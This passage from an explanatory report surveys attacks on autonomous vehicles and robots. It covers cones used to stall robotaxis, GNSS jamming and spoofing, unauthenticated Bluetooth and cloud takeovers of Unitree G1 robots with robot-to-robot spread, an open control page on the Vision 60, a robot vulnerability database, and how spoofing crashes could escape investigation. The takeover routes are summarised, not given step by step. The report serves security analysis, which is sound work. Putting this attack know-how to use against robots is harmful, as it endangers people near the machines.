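The last recall concerns a failure to retain a police officer's order. In May 2026 a Waymo car recognised and obeyed an officer's signal to stop at a junction. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the road ahead cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the traffic. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo said the system did not keep the order in force while the officer was out of sight. Storing the order, as production cars do with traffic signs, would probably have prevented the collision, but it would also prolong the effect of a signal from a fake officer.

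Several of these recall reports describe cars that detected the relevant object and then misjudged what it meant or what to do about it. None describes a camera and a LiDAR contradicting each other, but the descriptions are too brief to rule out a fusion error in some cases, particularly those involving chains and construction zones.

### Cones and satellite signals

People have also deliberately interfered with self-driving cars, mostly without any technology. In San Francisco in 2023, some people stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This required no knowledge of the software because it exploited the cars' cautious driving, as PlanFuzz did with boxes and parked bicycles. The immediate harm is delay, but a stopped car can also block an ambulance or fire engine.

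In 2023, a traffic cone placed on the bonnet could stop a driverless taxi. Seven Waymo cars drove into a closed lane in 2026 despite cones across the freeway. The situations were different, but together they show that counting detected cones would be a poor test of a driving system, because the car also has to infer why someone put the cones there.

In two of the 37 incidents involving Uber's test cars, a passing pedestrian damaged a stationary vehicle. The NTSB does not say whether the pedestrians did so deliberately.

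Attacks on GNSS are more technical and affect ships, aircraft and drones in service, especially near armed conflicts. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position and the crew can usually tell. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver still reports a position. Aircraft can fall back on inertial sensors and ground radio beacons, and ships on radar and a lookout, but small drones have fewer alternatives.

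We can't infer from those cases how a self-driving car would fare, because self-driving cars differ in how they use satellite positioning. Uber's car used GPS only to find its position when the operator switched the driving system on. After that it worked out where it was mainly by matching LiDAR data to a map, so spoofing GPS mid-trip should have had little effect. Apollo's localisation module fed GNSS positions into its filter throughout the drive, which made FusionRipper possible.

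### Taking over the robot directly

Someone who can send commands to a robot's motors doesn't need to deceive its sensors. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take full control of the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, from within Bluetooth range and without a password. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the robot accepted setup messages from anyone nearby, and Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in user without checking who owned the robot. These flaws, combined with others, gave the attacker control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers.

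Laflamme also reported that one compromised G1 could pass the attack to another in range. He tested this on only two robots in one room, so it is uncertain how far the attack would spread among many robots. Unitree fixed the cloud service in July, before he published, and released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme has not checked the firmware himself.

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use, let anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi open its control page without logging in. They could then watch its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control, even if the robot misbehaved. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, reported that there was no fix.

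Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes two earlier security problems in Unitree robots: a hidden remote-access service in the Go1 robot dog, which researchers discovered in 2025, and a Bluetooth flaw in several other models that could let an attack spread from robot to robot. Demonstrators at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, had also hijacked robots using voice commands and short-range radio. Recorded Future sells security intelligence and has an interest in alarming its customers, but its account of the G1's weaknesses agrees with Laflamme's later work on the same robot.

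Almost all of this comes from researchers working on their own machines. The exception in Recorded Future's account is a remote hacker who made Ecovacs robot vacuums shout obscenities and racial slurs at people. Even a harmless-looking household robot can therefore give a stranger a presence in someone's home. A flaw in Shark vacuums could have allowed this on a larger scale, because access data taken from one vacuum worked on others in the same cloud region. The manufacturer had fixed the flaw by July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it.

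On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the main figures from its first analysis.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws that need no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
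| Robot flaws with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 records required someone to touch the hardware. The last row is the group's own judgement, not a count of proven attacks.

Sensor fusion doesn't protect a robot if an attacker controls its computer. Even if the robot had five accurate sensors and a perfect voting rule, the attacker could ignore the result. Checking a language model's plan would not help either if the attacker sent commands after the check. A limit on force or speed can still protect people, as long as it runs on separate hardware that the attacker can't change.

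For many robots, exploiting a software flaw is probably the cheapest attack. Sato and colleagues' laser spoofer cost thousands of dollars and had to stay aimed at one moving LiDAR. An attack over Bluetooth needs a common radio and a program, and it gives the attacker control of the whole robot. Finding the flaw takes skill, but other attackers can then reuse the program.

Two things weaken that conclusion. A flaw database is more likely to include faults that someone can describe and assign to a product, so it will list many missing passwords and few attacks using mirrors or printed patches, even if both kinds of attack would work. Software flaws are also easier to remove. SharkNinja, which makes the Shark vacuums, fixed its flaw from the cloud without customers doing anything, but a software update can't stop a mirror from reflecting a laser pulse.

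The database also contains little information about robotaxis. In their attack, which delayed a car's sensor data, Shahriar and colleagues assumed that the attacker was already inside the car's internal network, and they didn't measure how hard it would be to get in.

### Why a spoofing crash could go unrecorded

None of the investigations and recall reports above attributes a collision to a false signal aimed at a car's camera or LiDAR. This is weak evidence that no such crash has happened, because these records cover only three companies and a few dozen events, and none of the investigators was specifically looking for spoofing.

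A careful investigator could miss a spoofing attack, because a spoofed LiDAR point enters the log as an ordinary distance measurement and a sensor that accepts a false signal would not normally report a fault. The log from Uber's car showed no sensor failure, but a well-made forgery could leave the same record. Detecting an attack might require the raw light signal, a recording from another sensor or a witness who noticed the equipment. If the system stored only the list of detected objects, a spoofed pedestrian and a false detection would look identical.

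Much of the data comes from the company under investigation. The NTSB relied on Uber for the log and playback of the Tempe crash. Exponent's public report on the Cruise collision has some details blacked out, including the direction the woman was moving when the first car hit her.

Cruise initially told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the woman but not that it had then dragged her, as Fortune (2024) reports from documents reviewed by Bloomberg News. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of this omission, Cruise later said. Koopman notes that the remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while the company's crisis team had to discover it for itself early the next morning. A brief, harmless swerve caused by a laser would be far easier to overlook than this injury,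 which happened on a public street with witnesses.

Published summaries can mislead even when the underlying investigation is sound. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman. In Koopman's timeline, drawn from the same investigation, the tracking failed two seconds before impact. Both statements can be true of different moments, but someone who read only the summary would look for the fault in the wrong place. NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, so a table of official causes would omit the software's changing labels for the pedestrian.

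Incident counts are also incomplete. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about chains and gates and cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo later supplied nine more, the earliest from February 2024, so the agency's list had missed at least one collision from that period. The recall reports give no mileage, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Attempted attacks that cause no crash may leave no public record, and successful attackers have strong reasons not to disclose what they did.

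A search that finds no spoofing is more informative if investigators know how many crashes they examined closely enough to detect it. If they examined 100 unexplained crashes that closely and found no spoofing, the true share of such crashes involving spoofing could still be about 3 per cent, because at that rate there would be roughly a 5 per cent chance of finding no cases in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With only ten crashes, the share could be as high as 26 per cent.
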